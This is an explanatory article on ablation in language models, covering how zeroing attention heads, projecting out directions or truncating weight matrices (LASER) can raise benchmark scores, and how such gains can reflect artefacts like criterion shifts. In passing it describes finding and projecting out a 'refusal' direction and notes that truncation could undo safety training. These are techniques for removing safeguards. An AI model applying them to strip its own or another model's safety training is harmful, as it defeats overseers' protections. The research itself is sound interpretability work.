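# When removing part of a language model's computation improves its behaviour

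## How researchers remove part of a model and score the result

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To learn what a part of the network does, researchers often use ablation, which means switching that part off, leaving the rest alone and running the model again. Ablation usually harms the model's performance or has little effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the ablation of attention heads, one kind of part, to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little.

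Removing part of a model occasionally improves its behaviour. The model may answer more questions correctly, repeat fewer falsehoods, or stop refusing harmless requests. The removal needs no new data or retraining, but whether it repairs the model depends on what the removed part did and what the score measures.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This description of how they work follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). A transformer first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and parts of the model read from it and add to it without overwriting it.

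The parts that add to the stream are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head gives each position in the text so far a weight and copies a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. A feed-forward layer is made up of neurons and works on one token's vector at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds its own fixed output vector multiplied by that number.

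At the end the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Because the stream is a sum, each score is a sum too:

$$z_{\text{token}} = \text{share of the starting vector} + \sum \text{shares of heads} + \sum \text{shares of feed-forward layers}$$

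Most models also rescale the vector just before this step, which complicates the sum a little.

Some experiments work with directions instead of heads or neurons. A direction is a line associated with a concept or behaviour in the space of possible activation vectors. To find a direction for refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the residual stream separately over prompts the model should refuse and over harmless prompts, then subtracts one average from the other.

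Researchers can find many directions at once by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild an activation vector from a few active pieces, $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Each $d_i$ is a feature, and people can often name what makes it active. Researchers switch a feature off by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from $h$. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reproduces the finding that people can name such features but chooses not to build on it, because the autoencoder is another model that researchers would first have to understand.

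### Ways of taking a part out

The crudest method sets a part's output $a$ to zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a multiplier, $a' = g\,a$, where $g$ is 1 to leave the part on and 0 to switch it off. Switching a part off also changes whatever later layers compute from its output. With other values of $g$, the same formula scales the part's contribution, so 0.5 halves it and 2 doubles it.

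*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A head might add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers will have adapted to that constant. Mean ablation therefore replaces the part's output with its average over some set of texts, $a' = \bar{a}$. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes it, zeroing removes both the average and whatever is specific to the input, while mean ablation removes only what is specific to the input. The effect of this choice varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that the accuracy losses under the two methods correlate at 0.988 or more in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero.

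Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a part's output with another value. The replacement deletes information, as intended, but it can also "spoof" later layers by feeding them something misleading. To keep spoofing low, they use the constant that hurts the model least. On a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, the loss from this constant was, for the median part, 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from using the mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a part on that task therefore came from using zero as the replacement, not from deleting information. A poor replacement value can exaggerate the harm of removing a part, and presumably it can also make removal look beneficial when it isn't.

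With a direction, one option is to project it out. For a vector $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The number $v \cdot h$ is how far $h$ extends along $v$, and projection sets it to exactly zero. If $v = (1, 0)$, for example, projection changes $h = (3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$. The alternative is to subtract a steering vector, $h' = h - \alpha v$, which subtracts the same amount whatever the value of $v \cdot h$. With $\alpha = 2$, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1, 4)$, but $(0.5, 4)$ becomes $(-1.5, 4)$, which extends in the opposite direction along $v$. So subtraction, unlike projection, can push a model beyond the absence of a behaviour and into its reverse.

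The last method edits the weights. Any weight matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$, writes along one output direction $u_i$, and has a strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, order the pieces from strongest to weakest, keep the first $r$ and drop the rest:

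$$W_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

All of these methods can leave the model in a state it never encountered in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper measured this kind of drift in three common interventions, but zeroing was not one of them. The drift is often harmless because it doesn't affect later layers, but sometimes it does harm. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that projecting out a direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

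An intervention can produce the right answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary text, which is harder to spot than nonsense. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four models and showed that interventions could succeed through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, on a grammar task. These interventions swap information in instead of deleting it, so the results apply only indirectly to ablation.

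### A worked example

Suppose a model has to finish "The capital of Australia is", and only two answers are in play. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Adds to "Canberra" | Adds to "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Head C | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Sydney's total is half a point higher than Canberra's, so softmax gives Canberra a probability of 38%. Zeroing head C changes the totals to 5.5 for Canberra and 3.0 for Sydney, which raises Canberra's probability to 92%. Canberra, the right answer, now wins because its score fell less than Sydney's.

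Adding up the parts' contributions is less accurate in real models, because removing one part changes what later parts compute. In a model of GPT-2's smallest size, Oskin removed the parts that contributed most to a prediction and found that its score fell by only 42 to 50% of what the addition predicts. It is also normal for parts to push against the chosen answer. Across 18 models, the total push away from the predicted token was a median of seven times the net push towards it. Oskin looked for parts that suppress one particular rival token and found none; the push against a losing token was no different from the push against any other. Lowering the right answer's score is therefore not enough to show that a part is faulty.

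### Scoring the change

The usual measure is a difference in accuracy. For a set of parts $S$,

$$\Delta(S) = \text{accuracy without } S - \text{accuracy of the intact model}$$

and a positive $\Delta$ is an improvement. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, choose which heads to remove on one set of questions, fix the choice, and only then compute $\Delta$ on a held-out set, meaning questions that played no role in the search. Without that step, trying many candidates will turn up a few lucky ones.

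A matched random control tests whether it matters which parts are removed. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) compares its chosen parts with 200 randomly sampled ones. The size of the parts also matters. In the same experiments, removing a whole feed-forward block damaged the model's text prediction so badly that the blocks had to be split into quarters and removed that way.

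### Why an improvement is surprising, and why it need not be

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the first and longest stage of training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$ over the whole training set. If slightly reducing a head's output would lower that average, training makes that change and keeps going. Training should therefore have already reduced the output of any head that only did harm to nothing.

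Training lowers the average loss over all the training text, but a benchmark covers only one task. Suppose that task makes up 0.1% of the text, and removing a head lowers the loss there by 1.0, a large improvement, but raises it by 0.002 everywhere else. The average loss still rises by about 0.001, so training keeps the head. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J. Truncating a late weight matrix raised the model's accuracy on factual questions, but perplexity on its training text (a measure of average loss, where lower is better) rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Nguyen and colleagues have proved, for a simplified model, that training can reach the best joint result on two tasks and still leave a head that harms one of them.

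Loss and accuracy can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. Loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the right token, while accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), models with lower loss did better on benchmarks in aggregate, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports cases where a model with lower loss did worse after further training on a task.

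So an improvement is possible without anything strange going on. That leaves open what kind of improvement it is.

### Four explanations

The removed part may have carried a learned bias, a tendency from training that pulls the model away from the answer the test counts as right. Training can produce such a bias because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, meaning how often a token followed a given phrase divided by how often the phrase occurred. If people write down a misconception more often than its correction, training makes the model more likely to repeat the misconception.

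The removed part may instead have been keeping information the model already had out of its answers, which is called suppressed knowledge. Models can represent information that their answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of several models as they read true and false statements, some of them negated. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several models that had only been pretrained didn't reflect this information. Later training fixed the problem. A probe shows only that information is present, so more evidence is needed to show that a particular part was blocking it.

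Task conflict occurs when a part harms one task because it serves another. Head C in the example might let the model correctly finish "The largest city in Australia is". Removing it would then fix the answer about the capital but break the one about the largest city, and a benchmark about capitals would measure only the improvement.

The remaining possibility is a measurement artefact, where the score rises but the behaviour it is meant to measure does not improve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On such a test, removing the part of a model that makes it say "I don't know" will raise its accuracy because some of its guesses will be correct.

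One artefact comes up often enough to need a definition. A criterion shift is a change in how readily a model gives one kind of answer, with no change in how well it tells cases apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of real cases a model flags and $F$ the share of other cases it flags by mistake, and let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then, as given by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*,

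$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence it takes before the model flags a case. Changing $c$ alone can raise or lower accuracy, depending on its starting value. Dong and colleagues tested five models on five benchmarks about when to act. Steering the models towards acting lowered accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark.

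Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, shows that a criterion shift can raise accuracy without making a model better at telling cases apart. Adding a "fear" direction to a model that inspects photographs of earthquake damage raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%. The published figures imply that false alarms rose from none to about 10 of the 28 other buildings. Overall accuracy still rose, from 38 of the 65 test cases to about 46, while $d'$, which measures how well the model separates unsafe buildings from the rest, fell by 0.493. The test set is small, and Zhou added a vector instead of removing one, but the same arithmetic applies to a removal. The change can still be useful, because a missed hazard can do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

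One result can fit more than one of these. Head C could be a learned bias if it reflects how much more often people write about Sydney than Canberra. It also suppresses knowledge, because it overrides the correct answer that layer A supplies, and it is useful for questions about large cities. If the quiz covers only countries like Australia, Brazil and Turkey, where the capital is not the largest city, any change that makes the model less likely to name a famous city will raise the score, even if the model is no better at identifying capitals.

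## LASER, an experiment in truncating late feed-forward weights

The truncated GPT-J matrix described earlier, which improved factual answers and slightly worsened ordinary text prediction, comes from a 2023 method called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). Researchers already knew they could discard most of a trained network's weights without much loss. They usually did so to save memory and hoped at best to keep accuracy steady. Sharma and colleagues found that truncating a single well-chosen matrix could raise accuracy, sometimes by a lot, without retraining.

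### The procedure

A LASER edit has three settings: the type of matrix, its layer, and the fraction $\rho$ of its rank to keep. Rank here means the number of simple pieces that add up to the matrix, and the edit keeps the strongest of them. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, a feed-forward matrix has 4,096 pieces, so $\rho = 0.01$ keeps 40 of them.

The method does not predict which settings will work, so Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations on 20% of a dataset, kept the most accurate one, and reported its accuracy on the other 80%. In early tests, heavily truncating the attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement, so the main search covered only the two matrices in each feed-forward layer. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Sharma co-wrote, counts nine levels of truncation per matrix,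 for a total of 504 candidate edits to GPT-J.

The search runs separately for each model and task, so the GPT-J results come from a different edited model for each test. The best edit was in the last layer (number 27, counting from 0) for recalling facts, in layer 24 for judging claims true or false, and in layer 14 for guessing a person's gender from a biography. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the best edit was in layer 7 and kept 80% of the rank.

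### The gain on CounterFact

The CounterFact result most needs explaining. CounterFact is a set of about 65,800 prompts built from Wikidata facts, such as that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was French. Intact GPT-J completed 13.1% of the test prompts correctly, and removing 99% of one matrix's rank raised this to 24.0%. The test portion has more than 50,000 prompts, so luck in the search can't explain a gain this large. Truncating several layers, each by its own amount, raised accuracy to 29.2%. A single edit helped two other models much less, raising RoBERTa from 17.3% to 19.3% and Llama 2 7B from 35.6% to 37.6%.

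Truncating feed-forward weights harmed GPT-J in early layers and began to help at around layer 20. If the model answered a prompt correctly at one level of truncation, it also did so at heavier levels, up to a point. Accuracy dipped again once truncation removed 99.95% of the matrix. Removing the whole matrix could still give better accuracy than leaving it intact, but it did worse than keeping the few strongest components.

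GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a fact and its answer. The edit improved accuracy most on facts that few documents mentioned. It also made the model more consistent across paraphrases. Among prompts the model had answered correctly before the edit, the share on which it got every paraphrase right rose by about 25 percentage points.

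Sharma and colleagues think truncation helps by removing noise that obscures rare, faintly stored facts. On the prompts that the edit fixed, the intact model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". To see what the discarded pieces contributed, they reversed the edit, keeping the weak pieces and dropping the strong ones. The model then produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked about someone's language. They suggest that the strong pieces hold the right answer, that the weak ones hold competing answers, and that the two together average out to a common word.

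The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but one of its side experiments fits it poorly. That experiment set the smallest individual numbers in the matrix to zero instead of dropping weak pieces, and accuracy on CounterFact rose by a similar amount. If both methods help, the benefit may come from weakening the late layer in general, rather than from removing noise stored in its weakest pieces.

### "The" and "Spain"

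Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied why models predict generic words such as "the". In English, "the" very often follows "in", and a model can learn this association by looking at one word. To predict "Spain" in a sentence about Madrid, it has to combine information from several words. Chen and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers tend to learn the one-word associations, while attention learns to use the rest of the context. On this account, truncating a late feed-forward layer weakens the association between "in" and "the", so the model predicts "Spain" instead.

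Their example is the prompt "Madrid is located in", given to Pythia-1B, a small open model. The first two columns below are their measurements. The third is calculated from those and shows what each word's probability would be if truncation had only taken probability from "the" and "a" and shared it among all other words in proportion to their original probabilities.

| Next word | Intact | Truncated | If only "the" and "a" had lost |
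|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

If the probability lost by "the" and "a" were simply shared out among the other words, "southern" and "northern" would end up about where they do, but "Spain" would end up well below its actual level. The sharing-out explains a little under half of the rise in "Spain", so the rest must have another cause. This suggests that the edit does more than delete a filler word, though the evidence comes from one prompt in one model.

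It is hard to call the intact model's answer a mistake, though. "The" is a good next word, and the model goes on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain. (Madrid is in the middle, but the test doesn't measure that error.) The truncated model writes that Madrid is located in Spain. Choosing "the" is wrong only if the test requires the country to come immediately. Chen and colleagues also note that the unedited model answers "Spain" when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of".

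Pythia's saved checkpoints show that the model predicts "the" with high probability after about ten training steps, long before it can supply the fact. It also predicts "the" at first after prompts like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is the name that appears only once. After about 2,000 steps, "Mary" becomes more probable than "the", and from then on truncation widens the gap. At step 14,000, over 100 such prompts, the correct name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" in the intact model and 12.3 times as probable in the truncated one.

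### A model small enough to take apart

To find out why the two kinds of layer have these different roles, Chen and colleagues built a two-layer transformer and a task deliberately biased towards a noise token. The vocabulary has that token and 65 ordinary characters, one of which is the trigger. Each sequence has its own answer, and the token after the trigger is the answer half of the time and the noise token the other half. With "q" as the trigger, "m" as the answer and "*" as the noise, a sequence might contain "q m" and later "q *" and "q m" before ending on "q". A model can find "m" in the earlier tokens, but one that uses only what usually follows "q" across sequences will predict "*".

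The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5. When the researchers deleted the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the secret answer a probability of about 0.98. Attention had learned to select earlier triggers followed by the answer and to skip those followed by noise, and the deleted layer had supplied the noise.

The intact model was correct to give the noise token a probability of 0.5, because that token came next half of the time in its training data. The deletion counts as an improvement only because Chen and colleagues tested the model on sequences with no noise.

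They also proved, for a simplified model with one layer of each kind, why the feed-forward layer picks up the habit first. Let $\Delta$ be the score for the noise token minus the highest score for any other token, $N$ the number of ordinary tokens and $\alpha$ the noise rate. After one training step starting from zero, with learning rates $\eta_f$ for the feed-forward layer and $\eta_v$ for attention, the two contributions are roughly

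$$\Delta_{\text{feed-forward}} \approx \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad \Delta_{\text{attention}} \approx \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}$$

With equal learning rates and 65 ordinary tokens, the feed-forward layer gets an update 65 times as strong as attention's. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly at the last position, while attention at this stage averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. Attention would also need on the order of $N$ examples to learn the habit reliably. By then the feed-forward layer has learned it, and a second theorem shows that attention's next step favours positions holding the right answer over those holding noise.

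A third result may help explain why LASER drops the *weakest* pieces. If the model has no feed-forward layer, a single attention matrix has to store both the answers and the noise, and Chen and colleagues show that the noise goes into the piece with the smallest singular value. They prove this for two ordinary tokens and a noise rate between 0.2 and 0.4. The full matrix keeps predicting noise at the rate $\alpha$, but with its weakest piece removed, it predicts noise less and less as training continues. This is the clearest available case of truncation filtering out noise, but it concerns attention matrices, where LASER brought little improvement.

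### Whether the model was suppressing what it knew

The CounterFact gain may reflect suppressed knowledge. The edit added nothing to GPT-J, so the model must already have contained the right answers, which were mostly rare facts that something else had been overriding.

The way Sharma and colleagues scored CounterFact is a reason for caution about GPT-J's gain of 10.9 points. GPT-J had only one token in which to answer, so "the" counted as a failure whatever would have come after it. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens and got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in them, and it gained only 2.0 points. This fits the idea that much of GPT-J's gain came from giving the answer sooner. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because RoBERTa also had a single token and gained only 2.0 points.

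Results on a second dataset, of facts from Wikidata, suggest that the one-token rule doesn't explain all of the improvement. GPT-J could write up to ten tokens there, enough for "the north of Spain", and the best edit still raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 65.9%. On many of those prompts, the intact model must have given a wrong answer or failed to reach one.

Both explanations fit the rarity of the recovered facts. The answer may already outscore "the" when documents mention a fact constantly, but come second when they mention it only a few times, so that weakening "the" is enough to put it first. This would produce the pattern Sharma and colleagues found even if the facts were stored without noise. It would not produce the wrong answers of the right kind that they got from the weak pieces alone, so their explanation probably accounts for some of the gain too.

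Most of it seems better described as task conflict than as suppression. The habit of writing "the" after "in" is useful in nearly all text, and GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rose slightly after truncation. In the Madrid example, the intact model also gave the fact when the prompt was three words longer. The answer was "suppressed" only in the weak sense that another word scored higher at that position. A stronger claim would need facts that the truncated model gives but the intact model fails to give under any reasonable prompt, and the CounterFact scores don't separate those out.

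### What followed

Later work also found the best results in the last few feed-forward layers. In *TRAWL*, Luo, Patel and colleagues (2024) stacked several matrices into a three-dimensional array and approximated them together. Working on one layer at a time, they raised GPT-J's accuracy on the Wikidata questions to 68.1%, slightly above LASER's result. However, compressing the first third of RoBERTa's feed-forward layers together reduced its accuracy on the same questions from 28% to 0.2%.

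*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives evidence against the idea that weak pieces are noise. It compared the weights of three models with random matrices. In several feed-forward matrices, the weakest pieces departed from the random pattern, and their directions lined up with directions in which the model's activations vary, which is a sign of learning. In Pythia, this alignment appeared late in training. Removing the weakest pieces raised perplexity. Removing them before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) seemed fairly harmless, but removing them afterwards did significant damage. Staats and colleagues therefore warn that truncating a model after safety training could undo some of that training.

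Sreeram and colleagues changed the explanation as well as the method. To avoid LASER's long search, they computed how the loss responds to a small change in each singular value,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^\top G\, v_i$$

where $G$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix. This needs one backward pass, and it picks out a handful of matrices worth trying. They also cut each matrix into blocks of rows and truncated the blocks separately. They found that 100 examples were often enough both to compute the gradients and to choose the edit, and they put this down to format. The phrasing of the prompts and the style of the answers repeat across a dataset, while the facts do not, so a small sample can teach the search only about the former.

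This is a good argument for CounterFact. Choosing LASER's edit on 100 prompts gave 23.2% accuracy, close to the full search's 24.0%, and 100 facts contain little information about tens of thousands of others. But the argument doesn't hold for every task. On FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, the full search raised GPT-J's accuracy from 50.2% to 56.2%, while an edit chosen on 100 examples reached only 50.4%.

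Chen and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also suggest that truncation helps with the format of answers. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight, accuracy went from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. Chen and colleagues think truncation helps reasoning by removing misleading word associations. A simpler explanation is that eight examples already show the model what an answer should look like, so truncation adds nothing and does some damage. If truncation did help reasoning, it would be odd for the benefit to disappear when the model has more examples to reason from.

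Apart from those GSM8K runs, the follow-ups have mostly tested GPT-J and RoBERTa, which were already old when LASER appeared. It is still unknown whether truncation would improve a current frontier model.

### The two-choice scores

Four of LASER's eight tests have only two possible answers. On these, Sharma and colleagues counted a response as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after the best edit:

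| Test | Labels | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | true / false | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning | entailment / non-entailment | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| FEVER | true / false | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Bios Gender | male / female | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |

The number 56.2 appears three times in the first row. RoBERTa and Llama 2 are very different models, and the test portion has about 4,700 items, so identical scores would be a strange coincidence if both models' answers depended on the questions. A model that answers "false" to everything would score 56.2% if that share of the items is false, which would explain all three figures. It would also explain why RoBERTa's "best" edit on this test left the score unchanged despite removing 99% of the rank of a matrix in its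 first layer. Llama 2's loss rose from 0.95 to 1.04 while its accuracy improved.

A later experiment shows the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, Elichi and Jbilou (2026) truncated GPT-J's last feed-forward layer and tested the model on 500 TruthfulQA items. Truncating either the input or the output matrix gave 56.00% accuracy, with losses of 0.977 and 1.021 respectively. Their own tensor method gave 56.40% for either matrix, which is two more correct answers.

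The second row of the table looks similar. The items test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, for instance whether "Emma knows that James thinks there is milk in the fridge" implies that James thinks so. RoBERTa and GPT-J both score 37.1% before editing, well below chance. In the 2025 follow-up, GPT-J's best score on this test is 62.9%. GPT-J's two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the intact model always gave one label and the edited model always gave the other. Sreeram and colleagues attribute a similar jump in a related run to noise in a small dataset, which had misled the original search.

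All of this is inference, because Sharma and colleagues give the size of each dataset but not how many items carry each label. A count of the labels could confirm or refute the reading. The answer matters because this jump from 38.3% to 62.9% is the largest gain over LASER that Sreeram and colleagues report, at 24.6 points. Their full search beats LASER on GPT-J by an average of 3.6 points over all eight tests, but by only 0.6 points when this test is excluded.

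Other versions of TruthfulQA prevent this but can have their own problems. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites a finding that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without looking at the questions. The paper uses a newer version that shows the model one right and one wrong answer in random order, so always picking the same position scores about 50%.

Constant answering can't explain the result on Bios Gender, where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% on tens of thousands of biographies of men and women. The edited model was matching labels to people. Yet its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20, which means that the typical probability it gave the right label, among all the words it could produce, fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy improved because the edited model more often ranked the right label above the wrong one, even though it gave both a low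 probability.

Accuracy could rise this way without the model getting any better at telling men's biographies from women's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "female" minus the score for "male" is about −0.5 for women and −4.5 for men. The model then separates the two groups perfectly but labels everyone male, and any edit that adds 2.5 to the difference makes every answer right. This would be a criterion shift, which signal detection measures can detect. It would also explain why the result depends so much on how the edit is chosen. In the follow-up, GPT-J's accuracy on this test ranged from 81.0% to 97.7% across different search methods. Separate accuracies for men and women would show whether the intact model leaned towards one label, but Sharma and colleagues report only the combined figure.

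## Switching off a few attention heads to raise a benchmark score

LASER gained little from truncating attention matrices, but other researchers have raised scores by switching off whole attention heads. Early examples came from studies of how many heads a model can do without. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT with no noticeable loss. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in another translation model. This lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.15 points.

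Michel and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Of the 96 heads in one part of their translation model, only 8 changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved it. The improvements were small, between 0.15 and 0.24 BLEU on a base of 36.05. At the significance level they used, about one head in 96 would show a significant change by chance.

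### Removing up to three heads

Nguyen and colleagues looked for small sets of attention heads whose removal improves a model's performance on a given task without further training. They call this capability enhancement localization. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters, with 576 or 672 heads each, on four benchmarks: arithmetic problems, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and writing short programs (MBPP).

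For each model and benchmark, they first zeroed every head on its own and scored the model on 2,000 questions (374 for MBPP). They kept the ten heads whose removal helped most, tried every set of up to three of them, which makes 175 sets, and chose the best. These are the accuracies on held-out questions, in per cent, before and after:

| Benchmark | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
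|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP | 500 | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve scores rose, which would be very unlikely if removal did nothing. Not every rise is large enough to trust on its own, though. A cautious way to check is to treat the two runs as if they had used different questions, which gives a standard error of

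$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $n$ is the number of questions. Both runs actually used the same questions, so the real noise should be smaller. By this measure, SmolLM3's gain of 13.1 points on arithmetic is seven standard errors. Llama's arithmetic gain and all six gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are more than two.

The other four gains don't pass this check. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is eight more correct programs out of 500, and Qwen's 1.8 points is nine. A net gain of eight would stand out from chance if 12 answers improved and 4 got worse, but chance could easily explain it if 40 improved and 32 got worse. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the split. Qwen's 14 extra correct arithmetic answers are uncertain for the same reason. Llama's 26 extra correct programs are probably a real gain, because chance could explain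 them only if removing the heads changed more than about a third of its answers.

The larger gains are real, but it is less clear what kind of improvement they represent. Nguyen and colleagues did not test each edited model on the other three benchmarks, so SmolLM3 may have become worse at other tasks as its arithmetic score rose. They also don't say which mistakes disappeared. The removal may have helped SmolLM3 calculate, or only made it give its answers in the form the scorer expected. On BoolQ, which has two possible answers, a criterion shift could produce a gain of two points.

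### How training can leave a harmful head in place

To show how a harmful head can survive training, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a very small model that learns two tasks at once. Its inputs are random signals $U$, $V$ and $W$, each either 1 or −1. In task A, the model receives $U$ and $V$ and should output $bV$, so it should ignore $U$. In task B, it receives $U$ and $W$ and should output $aU + cW$, so it needs $U$.

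The model has three attention heads. Its prediction works out to a weighted sum of the signals, $w_U U + w_V V + w_W W$, in which each weight is the total of what the three heads contribute. The weight on $U$ has to be the same in both tasks. The average squared errors on the two tasks are then

$$R_A = w_U^2 + (w_V - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_U - a)^2 + (w_W - c)^2$$

and training minimises the joint loss $L = \tfrac{1}{4}(R_A + R_B)$. Only task A uses $V$ and only task B uses $W$, so their weights settle at $b$ and $c$, which are exactly right. Task A needs a weight of 0 on $U$ and task B needs a weight of $a$. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, at $a/2$.

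The loss determines the total weight on each signal but not how the heads share it, and whether deleting a head can help depends on how they share it. If $a = 2$ and $b = c = 3$, then after training the weight on $U$ is 1 and each task has an error of 1. If every head held a third of every weight, deleting one would reduce the weight on $U$ to 2/3, which helps task A, but it would also reduce the weight on $V$ from 3 to 2, so task A's error would rise to about 1.44.

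Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not distribute the weights this way. A head's contribution to a signal depends on four trained numbers, all of which start close to zero. While they are small, the contribution is roughly their product, and each number grows at a rate set by the product of the other three. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then very fast, so a head that starts with a slightly larger contribution soon contributes far more than the others. Growth also slows as the total weight approaches its target. By the time the leading head supplies nearly all of the weight, the other two heads' contributions have barely grown, and they stay small.

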